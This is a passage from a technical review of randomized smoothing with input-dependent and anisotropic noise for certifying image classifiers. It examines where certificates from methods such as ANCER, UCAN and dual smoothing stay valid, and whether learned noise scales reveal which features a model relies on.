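Eiras and colleagues adapted this procedure to ellipsoids, which are harder to compare than balls. They begin with a quick test that encloses each ellipsoid in a ball. If the distance between the centres exceeds the sum of the balls' radii, the ellipsoids can't overlap. Otherwise they use an exact test. For ellipsoids with centres a and b and semi-axes α_i and β_i, they compute

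K(t) = 1 − Σ_i t(1 − t)(b_i − a_i)² / ((1 − t)α_i² + tβ_i²).

The ellipsoids are disjoint if K(t) is negative for some t between 0 and 1. The test works because any point in both ellipsoids also satisfies every weighted average of their equations, and a negative K(t) means no point satisfies the average with weight t. K is convex, so a one-dimensional search finds its minimum.

For example, take two ellipses with semi-axes 0.32 and 1.28, and place their centres 1 unit apart along the short axis. The enclosing balls have radius 1.28 and overlap, so the quick test is inconclusive. But K(0.5) = 1 − 0.25/0.1024 ≈ −1.44, so the ellipses are disjoint.

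When two ellipsoids with different classes overlap, ANCER replaces the new one with a ball small enough to avoid the old one, so that input loses the benefit of unequal noise. If the new input lies inside the old ellipsoid, ANCER abstains, because finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside another is difficult.

Conflicts were very rare in the experiments. Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different predictions on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Eiras and colleagues found a few overlaps, which they counted as abstentions, but never found an input inside the region of another input with a different class. Alfarra and colleagues think this is mainly because images in thousands of dimensions lie much further apart than the certified radii.

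But this is weak evidence that the tuned classifier is stable, because the memory contained ordinary test images and the danger comes from altered images very close to them. The stored regions rarely had to shrink in the experiments, but that doesn't show that the noise stays similar inside them.

The guarantee also depends on the order in which inputs arrive. Once the system has processed x, it will not give a conflicting answer to a later input in the region around x. In a typical attack, however, the system receives x + δ without having processed x, so its memory contains nothing about x and it classifies x + δ with freshly tuned noise. An attacker can even submit x + δ before x, so that the system stores the wrong class and then applies it to x.

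Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that memory alone, without smoothing, would give a sound procedure for any choice of radii. They argue that the results would be poor, because large radii would force wrong answers on later inputs and small radii would certify little. On a sparse test set, though, large radii would rarely force wrong answers. A system could give every image a radius just under half the distance to its nearest neighbour without creating any conflicts, and its certified accuracy at moderate radii would then equal its ordinary accuracy. The memory enforces consistency by looking up past answers, so this consistency is not evidence that the base classifier is robust.

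A memory-based system also needs considerable computation and storage. It has to tune the noise and run the full certification even when the user only wants a prediction. For ImageNet, each stored image and its noise scales take up about 1.2 megabytes, so a million entries would need about 1.2 terabytes. Eiras and colleagues suggest using search trees to speed up the comparisons and recommend the method for offline use. They also suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated, which would end the earlier guarantees.

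### Noise that changes slowly

Another approach is to let σ(x) vary, but so slowly that the change can't affect the vote. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly it has to vary, and in high dimensions the limit is discouragingly strict.

The difficulty is that Gaussian noise in high dimensions concentrates in a thin shell around the input x. With 3,072 features and σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy lies between 26.5 and 29 units from x, at an average distance of 27.7. Reducing σ by 5%, to 0.475, lowers the average to 26.3. A base classifier that returns A more than 27 units from x and B closer in would return A on 98% of the copies at σ = 0.5 but B on 98% of them at σ = 0.475, so the smoothed prediction would flip even though x hasn't moved.

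Súkeník and colleagues repeat the Neyman–Pearson argument with scale σ₀ at the certified input and σ₁ at the other. When the scales differ, the worst-case classifier's boundary is a sphere instead of a flat plane. They prove that if σ₁/σ₀ falls below a threshold, no certificate based on p_A can cover any input that uses σ₁, however close it is:

| Data | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
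| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

A similar limit applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, constant noise with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of about 1.5. With varying noise, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every image within that distance to have a noise scale above 0.476. The scales actually have to be even closer to 0.5, because the thresholds don't account for the shift in the input itself.

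They make this usable by limiting how fast log σ can change. If it changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, every input at distance R from x has a σ between σ₀e^(−ρR) and σ₀e^(ρR). The certified radius is then the largest R at which the worst-case classifier cannot flip the vote at either extreme. They set the noise using the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, assuming that isolated images tend to lie further from a decision boundary.

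Súkeník and colleagues tested rates of 0.01 and 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 units apart, so at a rate of 0.01 the largest scale in the dataset can be at most 1.74 times the smallest. Because the scale could vary so little, the gains were small. The method improved on constant noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST at base scales of 0.12 and 0.25, but was generally worse at 0.5. The differences in ordinary accuracy were not statistically significant. Numerical problems prevented them from running the method on ImageNet.

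Their theorem doesn't cover separate scales for each feature, but the same difficulty arises. With thousands of features, small differences in scale can add up, so two noise distributions become easy to tell apart when the root-mean-square relative difference between their scales is more than a few percent. ANCER's ascent uses random draws, so even two runs on the same image could plausibly differ by this much.

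### Learned noise with a limited rate of change

Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, let a neural network choose σ(x) and constrain its weights so that the scale changes by at most Lip(σ) per unit of distance. They use soft smoothing, keep σ(x) above a floor σ_min, and rescale the base classifier's outputs so that every class probability stays between p_min and 1 − p_min. Under these conditions they prove that the valid radius is the gap divided by

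L = (1 + 2·Lip(σ)·K)/σ_min,

where K depends on p_min and the number of features d. If the noise is constant, Lip(σ) is zero and the radius is the usual σ times the gap. Unlike the memory methods, this one certifies the system that actually recomputes its noise, and it stores no earlier inputs.

K is large in high dimensions, which makes the certified radius small. Bergstrom and colleagues leave its behaviour there open, but the normal approximation gives roughly √(d/2) for large d. For MNIST, with 784 features and their p_min of 10⁻⁷, K is about 21. Their experiment sets Lip(σ) = 0.5 and σ_min = 0.65, which makes L about 34. The limits on the class probabilities cap the gap at 5.2, so the formula can't certify a radius above about 0.15. Constant noise at σ_min could certify a radius of up to 3.4.

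Yet they report that their method matches constant noise with σ = 1 at large radii, and plot certified accuracy for radii up to 3. Those curves don't fit the stated constants. Perhaps the experiment used different settings, or the code computes a different radius. Until that is resolved, we can learn little from the MNIST results about how useful the theorem is.

The theorem agrees well with the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found. The radius stays at least half of what constant noise at σ_min would give only if Lip(σ) is below about 0.023, which at a scale of 0.65 is a change of 3.6% per unit of distance.

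### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, allow the noise to vary widely between inputs as long as it is constant around each one. If σ(x) has the same value everywhere within distance R_σ of an input, the ordinary theorem applies inside that ball. The valid radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, the radius certified for the class with the noise frozen at its value for that input. They also formalized the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

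To establish R_σ, they use randomized smoothing a second time. A noise estimator treats the allowed scales, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, as if they were classes. The system then works as follows:

1. Add noise with a fixed scale of 1.0 to many copies of the input, and let the estimator vote on which scale to use.
2. Compute R_σ from this vote. No smaller perturbation can change the chosen scale.
3. Add noise with the chosen scale to new copies, and let the base classifier vote on the class.
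4. Compute R_c from the second vote, and report the smaller of the two radii.

Each vote may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability stays within the usual 0.001. Splitting the allowance this way barely reduces the radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and p_A = 0.99, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

Sun and colleagues avoid the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues because their noise is constant inside the certified ball, and the limits apply only when two inputs use different noise scales. Sun and colleagues instead attribute this to their proof, which is based on Lipschitz continuity.

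The estimator is trained on images labelled with the noise scale that gives each one the largest radius. The classifier can then be fine-tuned on noise at the estimated scale. Training takes about 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet the labelling alone took 128 GPUs about 42 hours. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies takes 22.6 seconds, 60% more than the 14.1 seconds needed with fixed noise.

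The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet. It includes Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest scale at which it can certify the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74% | 64% | 52% | 35% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56% | 48% | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 68% | 55% | 40% | 28% | 16% |
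| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74% | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% |
| Multiscale | 75% | 56% | 41% | 31% | 25% |

Fine-tuned dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the middle radii. But fixed noise with σ = 0.5 does at least as well as fine-tuned dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, and its classifier had no fine-tuning. The advantage of dual smoothing is that a single system covers the whole range of radii, whereas fixed noise with σ = 0.5 can certify nothing at radius 2. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned dual system has a certified accuracy of 45% at radius 0.5 and 7% at radius 2.0, compared with 49% and 0% for fixed noise with σ = 0.5.

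A valid guarantee for tuned noise is possible, but it removes much of the benefit of tuning. The estimator sometimes picks a poor scale, and sometimes picks a good one but can't certify that choice out to the radius the classifier could support. Adding a fourth scale, 0.75, to the three options on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41% to 35%, before any fine-tuning of the classifier.

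In principle the estimator could choose from a short list of noise matrices instead of single scales, because the proof only requires the noise to be the same throughout the region. The certified region would then be the part of the ellipsoid where the estimator's choice is also certified. Isotropic noise in the estimator would cut off the ellipsoid's long axes, so the estimator's noise would also have to be wide in those directions. This scheme doesn't cover ANCER, which tunes thousands of scales freely for each image.

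### When no repair is needed

If every input gets the same noise matrix, Σ(x) and Σ(x + δ) are equal and the certificate covers the deployed system. The developer can choose the matrix in any way, such as averaging ANCER's matrices, training UCAN's dataset-wide generator or setting the scales by hand, provided it stays fixed afterwards. Even tuning it on the test set would leave the certificates valid, although the accuracy figures would be too optimistic. The matrix can also depend on information that an attacker can't change, such as which of several cameras took the picture.

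A frozen certificate is also enough for someone who only wants to study the base classifier. The researcher already has the clean input x, so there is no need to recover it or recompute the noise. The certificate guarantees, at the stated confidence, that f most often returns the same class when noise with covariance Σ(x) is added to any point in the ellipsoid. This holds whatever noise a deployed system would use. Two certificates can give different classes for the same point and both be correct, because they describe how f responds to different amounts of noise. In the interval example, this is true of the certificate for A at σ = 0.2 and the one for B at σ = 3.

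## What should a small learned variance mean?

A small learned variance on a feature might suggest that the model relies on that feature, because gradient ascent presumably kept the noise low where more of it would have reduced the votes for the model's answer. Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, turned this inference into a definition. They look for the largest box around an input inside which the classifier's answer stays the same, and they score a feature as relevant if the box is narrow along it. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, also interpret a narrow side of a certified box as a sign that the model puts more weight on that feature.

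For some simple classifiers, we can solve for the best noise exactly and check whether the inference holds. We derived the solutions ourselves from the formulas for the gap and the proxy radius, except where we name a source.

### What "relies on" can mean

Local sensitivity is how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For a differentiable model, it is the size of the derivative.

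A learned noise scale measures joint tolerance, which is how much a feature can vary, while all the others vary too, before the class loses its lead. Joint tolerance can differ greatly from sensitivity. In the earlier example of a thin strip that belongs to a rival class, changing the second feature by 0.4 flips the base classifier, yet a noise scale of 3 on that feature enlarges the certified ball.

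Sufficiency and necessity are properties of sets of features. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues regard them as the basis of every successful explanation. Under the strict definition in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees that the model predicts the same class, whatever values the other features take.

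*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity statistically. A set S of features is sufficient if the model's average output, with S fixed and the other features drawn from a reference distribution, is within ε of the original output. S is necessary if the average output, with the features in S drawn at random and the others fixed, is within ε of the average with every feature drawn at random. A sufficient set need not be necessary, because the features outside it may also be enough to determine the output.

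Soft smoothing with noise on only some features computes this kind of average, with a reference distribution centred on the input. A learned matrix is a graded version of the same test. If a few features have little noise, the rest have a lot, and the class still has by far the highest average score, then those few features are close to a sufficient set, though they may not be necessary. Hara and colleagues' own test has the same limit. They turn the low-scoring pixels grey and check whether the predicted class stays the same, which tests only whether the remaining pixels are sufficient.

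### The linear case

Let f return class A when wᵀx + b is positive, and let m be the value of this score at an input in class A. Noise with scales σ_i adds a random amount to the score, with mean zero and variance S = Σ w_i²σ_i². Class A therefore gets a share Φ(m/√S) of the votes, and the gap is

r = m/√(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²).

The certified ellipsoid has semi-axes a_i = rσ_i. For any choice of noise scales σ_i, these satisfy Σ w_i²a_i² = m², which means the ellipsoid just touches the decision boundary. The objective only picks one of these ellipsoids.

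To maximise the proxy radius, set the derivative of its logarithm to zero for each feature:

1/(dσ_i) − w_i²σ_i/S = 0, so w_i²σ_i² = S/d.

At the optimum, every feature contributes the same amount of noise to the score, so the noise scales are proportional to 1/|w_i|. The semi-axes are m/(√d·|w_i|). Multiplying all the scales by a common factor changes nothing, so only their ratios are informative.

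For example, let w = (4, 1) and m = 2. The semi-axes are 0.354 and 1.414, compared with a radius of 2/√17 = 0.485 for isotropic noise. The first feature has four times the weight of the second and gets a quarter of the noise, so here the learned scales recover the weights up to sign and a common factor.

Liu and colleagues point out that the largest certified box has the same shape at every input if the boundary is linear. The shape can vary when the boundary is curved. Eiras and colleagues show two inputs to the same two-dimensional classifier, where the best region is nearly round at one input and clearly stretched at the other. So a matrix learned at one input describes the classifier only around that input.

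Even in the linear case, the scales don't determine which features are sufficient. Suppose b = 0 and both features range from −2 to 2. The inputs (0.6, −0.4) and (0.1, 1.6) both have a score of 2, so they get the same noise. At (0.6, −0.4), fixing the first feature guarantees class A, because the score can't fall below 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. At (0.1, 1.6), neither feature guarantees the class by itself.

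With more than two classes, w is the weights for the top class minus the weights for its closest rival. If fur raises the scores of two dog breeds equally, it has zero weight in the choice between them, although it may distinguish a dog from a car. The noise scales therefore depend on which rival is closest. Hara and colleagues worried that similar breeds would constrain their box too tightly, so they allowed it to cross the boundary at a penalty.

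### The argument, premise by premise

For a trained network, getting from "this feature has a small noise scale" to "the model relies on this feature" takes at least six premises:

1. The objective rewards noise on every feature, so a scale stays small only if more noise would lose votes.
2. There is one best pattern, and the ascent finds it from any starting point.
3. Noise on each feature loses votes by itself, regardless of how the features vary together.
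4. The noise scales are in comparable units.
5. Training the classifier on noisy inputs didn't change which features it uses.
6. "Relies on" refers to the model's behaviour, not to a relation between the feature and the true class.

Each of them fails for some very simple classifier.

### When the objective sets the pattern

The table shows the best regions for the same linear classifier, with w = (4, 1) and m = 2, under five objectives. The last two use boxes instead of noise, and their sizes are half-widths.

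| Quantity maximised | Size along feature 1 | Size along feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy radius | 0.354 | 1.414 | 4 |
| Average noise scale, for a given variance of the score | 0.121 | 1.940 | 16 |
| Radius of the largest ball inside | 0.485 | 0.485 | 1 |
| Volume of a box | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of a box's widths, half-widths capped at 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 12 |

One version of UCAN rewards the average noise scale. For a fixed linear classifier, this makes the scales proportional to 1/w_i², which exaggerates the difference between the weights.

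Maximizing the radius of the largest inner ball would give all features with nonzero weight the same noise scale. That radius is m·min σ_i/√S, which can't exceed m/‖w‖ and reaches that value only if those scales are equal. ANCER's original constraint, that the ellipsoid must contain the best isotropic ball, has the same effect on a linear classifier. The learned variances would then separate used features from unused ones but not distinguish a weight of 4 from a weight of 1.

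The relaxed problem that Eiras and colleagues solve falls between these extremes, because it adds κ times the inner ball's radius to the proxy radius. The ratio t of the second noise scale to the first satisfies t² + 2κt^(3/2) = 16, as long as t is above 1. The ratio is 4 for κ = 0, falls to 2.7 for κ = 1, and is 1 for any κ of 7.5 or more. Anyone comparing two published patterns has to know κ before attributing a difference in contrast to the classifiers.

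Hara and colleagues maximise the sum of the widths. *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization* (Ikeno and Hara, 2018) does the same, but replaces the original linear approximation with gradient ascent. For a linear classifier, the box stays within the class as long as Σ|w_i|a_i ≤ m, where a_i is the half-width on feature i and m is the margin. Each unit of half-width therefore uses up |w_i| of the margin. The sum is largest if we widen the feature with the smallest |w_i| up to the cap, then the next smallest, until the margin is used up. As a result, almost every half-width is either zero or at the cap. With weights of 1.1 and 1, a margin of 2 and a cap of 1.5, the half-widths are 0.45 and 1.5, although the two features matter almost equally.

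The cap can also hide a real difference between features. Hara and colleagues set it at 0.1 because their linear approximation holds only near the input. With w = (4, 1) and m = 2, both features reach the cap, since together they use only 0.5 of the margin of 2.

Some upper limit is necessary, though, because the noise on an unused feature can grow forever, so the proxy radius has no maximum. The reported scale then reflects only the cap or, in ANCER, how far 100 updates can move it. A weak feature can reach the same limit, since weights of 4 and 0.001 give optimal scales that differ by a factor of 4,000. A large scale is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's tolerance to noise in that feature.

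### When either of two features is enough

Suppose f returns class A if |x₁| < 1 or |x₂| < 1, and the input is (0, 0). With a noise scale of 0.4 on the first feature, 98.8% of the noisy copies satisfy |x₁| < 1, so at least that share is classified as A however much noise the second feature gets. By symmetry, the noise on the first feature can be arbitrarily large if the noise on the second is small. The noise can't be arbitrarily large on both, because then almost every copy would fail both conditions.

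Two runs of the ascent on the same input can make different features look unused. At the best isotropic scale, where ANCER starts, symmetry makes the exact gradient of the proxy radius zero for both scales. But this point is a saddle. Changing the scales from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.533 keeps their geometric mean the same and raises the gap from 3.6 to 3.9. Sampling error therefore pushes the ascent to one side or the other, and the ratio of the larger scale to the smaller then grows without limit.

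When ANCER's extra term for the inner ball is included (κ above zero), slightly increasing either scale alone lowers the objective, so exact ascent would stay at equal scales and both features would look equally important. A reader could not tell from any of these patterns that either feature alone is enough.

If the bands have no outer edge, both features can look unused. Let f return A if x₁ > 0 or x₂ > 0, and consider the input (1, 1). As both noise scales grow, A's share of the votes falls only to 3/4, so the gap never drops below 0.67 and the certified region grows without limit. The certificate is correct, because under very heavy noise the smoothed classifier returns A at every input in that region. But f returns B whenever both features are negative, so the smoothed classifier is by then quite different from f.

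Logical explanations have the same ambiguity. In an example from *ExplAIner* (2026), the input (1, 1, 1, 1) has two minimal sufficient sets of features, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes a standard way to find such a set, which is to drop features one at a time and restore a feature only if dropping it would let the class change. In the example with two bands, this method always keeps the feature it tests last.

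A closer parallel to learned noise is the inflated explanation of *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), which gives each feature in a sufficient set the largest range that still guarantees the class. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) widens these ranges one feature at a time. Even for a linear classifier, the order can determine which feature gets all the room. With weights w = (4, 1) and margin m = 2, widening the first feature first lets it fall by 0.5 and leaves the second no room to fall. In the opposite order, the second feature can fall by 2 and the first cannot fall at all. Gradient ascent on the proxy radius avoids this dependence on order because it adjusts all the scales together and splits the margin between them.

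The definitions of sufficiency and necessity describe the example with two bands better than any noise pattern does. Each feature alone is sufficient but not necessary, while the pair is both, provided samples from the reference distribution rarely fall in either band. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes searching for a set of features that scores well on a weighted average of the two criteria, and this search would correctly select the pair.

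Redundancy can also hide the importance of a group of columns. Suppose ten columns of a table contain the same number, each with weight 0.4, and another column has weight 1. Maximising the proxy radius gives each of the ten 2.5 times as much noise as the single column, so the single column looks the most important. But if the repeated number rises by 1, all ten columns change together and the score moves by 4. Independent noise understates this effect because the ten random changes partly cancel.

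If the same random number were added to all ten columns, and the objective counted them as one feature, the group would get a quarter of the single column's noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph behave much like repeated columns. Hara and colleagues partly allow for this by dividing each colour channel into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and using one pair of widths per patch.

### When features act together

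Suppose m = 2 and f returns class A if x₁ − x₂ is positive, as in the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels. The weights are 1 and −1, so both features get the same noise and both semi-axes are 1.414. The diagonal matrix doesn't show the unlimited tolerance in the direction (1, 1), and it would be the same for a classifier that uses the sum x₁ + x₂.

Correlated noise tells the two apart. With equal scales and a correlation of ρ, the proxy radius for the difference classifier is

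R̃ = (m/√2) · ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))^(1/4).

A correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by 2.1, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Negative correlation has the same effect for the sum classifier.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* gives a similar example, where the prediction holds as long as features 3 and 5 are equal. A list of features to fix doesn't capture that rule. For certified boxes, Liu and colleagues suggest that future work learn a rotation as well as the widths, since the rotation would show how features combine.

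A linear classifier tolerates unlimited noise parallel to its boundary, which covers all but one dimension of the input space. With w = (4, 1), for instance, moving the input along (1, −4) leaves the score unchanged. A full covariance matrix can align its noise with these directions, so the volume has no maximum, and the only information in the pattern is the direction of w.

### Units and the spread of the data

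Measuring age in months instead of years divides its weight by 12 and multiplies its optimal noise scale by 12. The model hasn't changed, so the raw scales of features in different units can't be compared.

A natural remedy is to divide each noise scale by s_i, the standard deviation of that feature in the data. If the learned scales are 2 years for age and 3,000 dollars for income, and the standard deviations are 15 years and 40,000 dollars, the ratios are 0.13 and 0.075. Income therefore has the smaller tolerance relative to how much it varies. For a linear classifier, the ratio is proportional to 1/(|w_i|s_i), where |w_i|s_i is the typical size of the change in the score due to feature i. The covariance-based limits of Erdemir and colleagues rescale uncorrelated features in the same way.

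Dividing afterwards is enough only if the objective doesn't depend on the units. The proxy radius meets this condition because a change of units multiplies every volume by the same factor. The smallest noise scale, the inner ball's radius and a lower limit of σ̄ on every scale all depend on the units, so objectives that use them require standardising the features before learning the noise.

Pixels share the same units, but some vary more than others across images. If a pixel is black in every training image, ordinary training without a penalty on large weights leaves the weights attached to it at their random starting values. Noise on this pixel can then change the class, so its learned noise scale may be small. The network is sensitive to the pixel, but this never affects its answer on images like those in the training set. Dividing the learned scale by the pixel's standard deviation, which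 is zero, correctly gives an infinite tolerance.

### When the classifier has trained on noise

Most base classifiers in this field learn from noisy inputs, which changes the features they use. A linear model fitted by least squares shows how. Averaged over noise of scale σ, the squared error equals the error on clean inputs plus σ²Σw_i², so noise acts as a penalty on large weights. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight shrinks to

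w_i = w_i* · s_i²/(s_i² + σ²),

where w_i* is the weight that clean training would give.

When a classifier is trained with noise of σ = 0.5, a feature with standard deviation 1 keeps 80% of its weight, but one with standard deviation 0.1 keeps only 4%. The optimal noise for each feature is proportional to 1/|w_i|, so relative to the first feature, the second gets 21 times as much noise as it would in a model trained on clean inputs. This large noise scale accurately describes the classifier trained with noise, but it is not evidence that a model trained on clean inputs for the same task would ignore the feature.

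Training the noise and the classifier together, as UCAN does, can make matters worse. Suppose two columns contain the same number, and training alternates between two steps. The first step fits the weights w_i under the current noise scales σ_i, which makes the weights proportional to 1/σ_i². The second finds the noise that maximises the proxy radius, which makes the new scales proportional to 1/|w_i|, and so to the square of the old ones. Each round therefore squares the ratio between the scales. An accidental ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, and reaches 21 after five rounds. The classifier ends up using one column and ignoring the other. The noise pattern correctly shows this, but the starting values, rather than any difference in the data, determined which column the classifier uses.

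### Features unrelated to the class

A model can also depend heavily on a feature that has no statistical relation to the right answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the true class z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is x₁ = z + η, where η is random interference, and the second is the interference alone, x₂ = η. x₂ alone is no help in predicting the class, but x₁ − x₂ equals z. The paper calls x₂ a suppressor variable.

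The best classifier has weights 1 and −1, so both features get the same learned noise. In the general version of the example, each feature has its own interference, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights then have the ratio w₂/w₁ = −cs₁/s₂. With the variances of 0.8 and 0.5 from one of their illustrations and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 1% larger in magnitude than the informative feature's, so its learned noise would be slightly smaller.

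Wilming and colleagues would count this as a mistake. They propose calling a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class, and they prove that gradients, pixel removal and permutation tests all fail this standard because they give x₂ some importance. Learned noise also fails it. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and a noise scale can only be evidence of influence. x₂ does influence the decision. If η has a standard deviation of 1, replacing x₂ with its value from another random input lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 76%.

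## What have learned noise patterns shown about trained classifiers?

Researchers have drawn few conclusions about classifiers from learned noise, mostly from looking at a handful of pictures. The best measurements come from a related method that uses no noise and searches for the largest box around an image inside which the classifier provably gives the same answer.

### One noise map for a whole dataset

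Hong and colleagues show examples of noise from their UCAN generators, which they trained to enlarge the certified volume. They report that the dataset-wide maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 put less noise on the key area of the image, but that the ImageNet map does not. They judged this by eye and didn't measure how well the low-noise region matches the object. The hand-drawn maps also have less noise in the middle, but only because they drew them that way.

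The MNIST result may have more to do with the dataset than with the classifier. Each MNIST digit fits in a 20 × 20 square within a 28 × 28 image, so about half of the pixels are black in nearly every image. Any classifier trained with noise can learn to ignore those pixels, whatever it does with the rest. CIFAR-10 photographs also tend to have the object in the middle. We would therefore expect a map with less noise in the centre from the framing of the images alone.

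On MNIST, the certified regions reach a proxy radius of about 6. With 100,000 votes the gap can't exceed 3.8, so the geometric mean of the noise scales must be at least 1.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel gets noise larger than the difference between black and white. The classifier, a small two-layer convolutional network, evidently needs little information from many of its 784 inputs.

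Hong and colleagues suggest that the generator found no constant key area for ImageNet because the data are so complicated, which is plausible since the objects in these photographs vary more in size and position. Alternatively, the generator may have failed to find a pattern that exists. It has to produce 301,056 numbers for ImageNet, a scale and a mean shift for each feature, compared with 1,568 for MNIST. So a map without a clear pattern is weak evidence that the classifier has no preferred region.

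The hand-drawn maps come closer to an experiment. With scales averaging about 1, they gave a better trade-off between accuracy and certified volume than uniform noise of scale 1, so a classifier trained with noisy edges and a clearer centre can do well. But Hong and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a reversed map with the most noise in the centre, so the improvement could come from having less noise on some pixels, wherever they are. This is plausible because Li's intrusion detectors did about as well with noise on randomly chosen features as with noise on the intended ones.

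In all these experiments, the classifier was trained with the same noise later used to certify it. The maps therefore describe classifiers that had adapted to that noise, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way might use the edges of the image more.

### Noise generated for each image

The generator that produces separate noise for each image shows even less about which features matter. Nearly all of its noise scales are close to their upper limit of 1, so a pixel that could tolerate a scale of 10 looks the same as one that could barely tolerate 1.

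Hong and colleagues note that the object remains recognisable under this noise, which the large mean shifts can explain. The generator can shift each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 features by up to 1 in either direction, so two images with opposite shifts could end up 111 units further apart. Noise with a scale of 1 has a standard deviation of only 1 along the line between them. A much smaller shift would still be enough for the classifier to identify which class the generator favours.

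A map of mean shifts shows how the generator changes the image to make it easier to classify, not how much noise the classifier tolerates at each pixel. A large shift on a pixel could mean that the classifier relies on that pixel, or only that it was an easy place for the generator to add a signal.

The earlier generator of Hong and Hong is trained with a loss term that penalizes large shifts, which UCAN's stated loss lacks. But its noise scales are hard to interpret for another reason. The loss pulls only the smallest scale toward the target σ₀, and no term favors noise on the other pixels. If a pixel doesn't affect the classifier's output, neither the classification error nor the target pushes that pixel's noise up or down, so its scale may stay wherever the generator's initial weights put it. Hong and Hong show the two maps for one image and don't draw conclusions about the classifier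 from them.

They also tested the system on images that an attacker had already altered. On ImageNet, with σ₀ = 1, they changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 before certification. With learned noise, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 57% to 40%, compared with a fall from 44% to 30% for fixed isotropic noise. At radius 2.5, it fell from 34% to 20% with learned noise, compared with 15% to 7% for fixed isotropic noise.

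Hong and Hong argue that the mean shift moves an altered image back toward its correct class. But their system and the one with fixed noise both lost about 30% of their correct answers at radius 0, and if the shift had a strong corrective effect, their system should have lost much less. A simpler explanation is that the generator is often fooled too, and then shifts the image toward the wrong class.

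### The shape of ANCER's regions

ANCER learns noise patterns for networks already trained with isotropic noise, so the patterns can't be the result of joint training. Eiras and colleagues examined the certified region of one CIFAR-10 image along the eigenvectors of a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels. This probability curves most sharply along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

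They drew two slices through the region:

- In the plane of the two most sharply curved directions, the anisotropic region was hardly better than the isotropic ball.
- In the plane of the most and least curved directions, the anisotropic region was clearly larger.

This fits the curvature identity, which predicts less noise where the class probability bends sharply downward. However, many directions tie for least curved. An ordinary ResNet with ReLU activations is piecewise linear up to its final softmax layer, so with 10 classes the Hessian of a class probability has at most 9 nonzero eigenvalues. The other 3,063 or more directions all have exactly zero curvature, and which of them the software lists last is arbitrary.

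The picture is still informative if we treat that last direction as a typical one. The ellipsoid's half-length along a direction u of length 1 is

r / √(u₁²/σ₁² + … + u_d²/σ_d²).

The region's half-length is about the same along any two directions that are spread evenly over the pixels, however uneven the noise scales are. The region can be shorter along the sharply curved directions only if those directions are concentrated on pixels with little noise. So for this image, ANCER seems to have kept the noise low on the pixels where the probability curves most. Eiras and colleagues give no numbers for the comparison and don't repeat it for other images.

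They also show several test images next to altered versions that lie outside the isotropic ball but inside the ellipsoid. The original and altered images look practically identical. These pairs confirm that the ellipsoid covers changes the ball leaves out, but they don't show which features the network uses.

### Certified boxes

Liu and colleagues give much more data. They look for the largest box around each test image within which the network's prediction provably stays the same. The box has a separate half-width a_i for each pixel. The certificate applies to the base classifier itself and involves no noise, votes or statistical confidence.

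They maximise Σ log a_i, which is the logarithm of the box's volume up to a constant. Unlike ANCER, they have no lower limit on individual widths and no extra reward for the narrowest one. The method works as follows:

1. For the current half-widths, compute a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score, each valid throughout the box.
2. Subtract each rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. The proof succeeds if every difference exceeds a small positive constant.
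3. Adjust the half-widths by gradient descent to increase the volume, with a penalty for any difference that is too small.
4. Update the weights on the penalties and repeat. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to handle constraints in optimisation.
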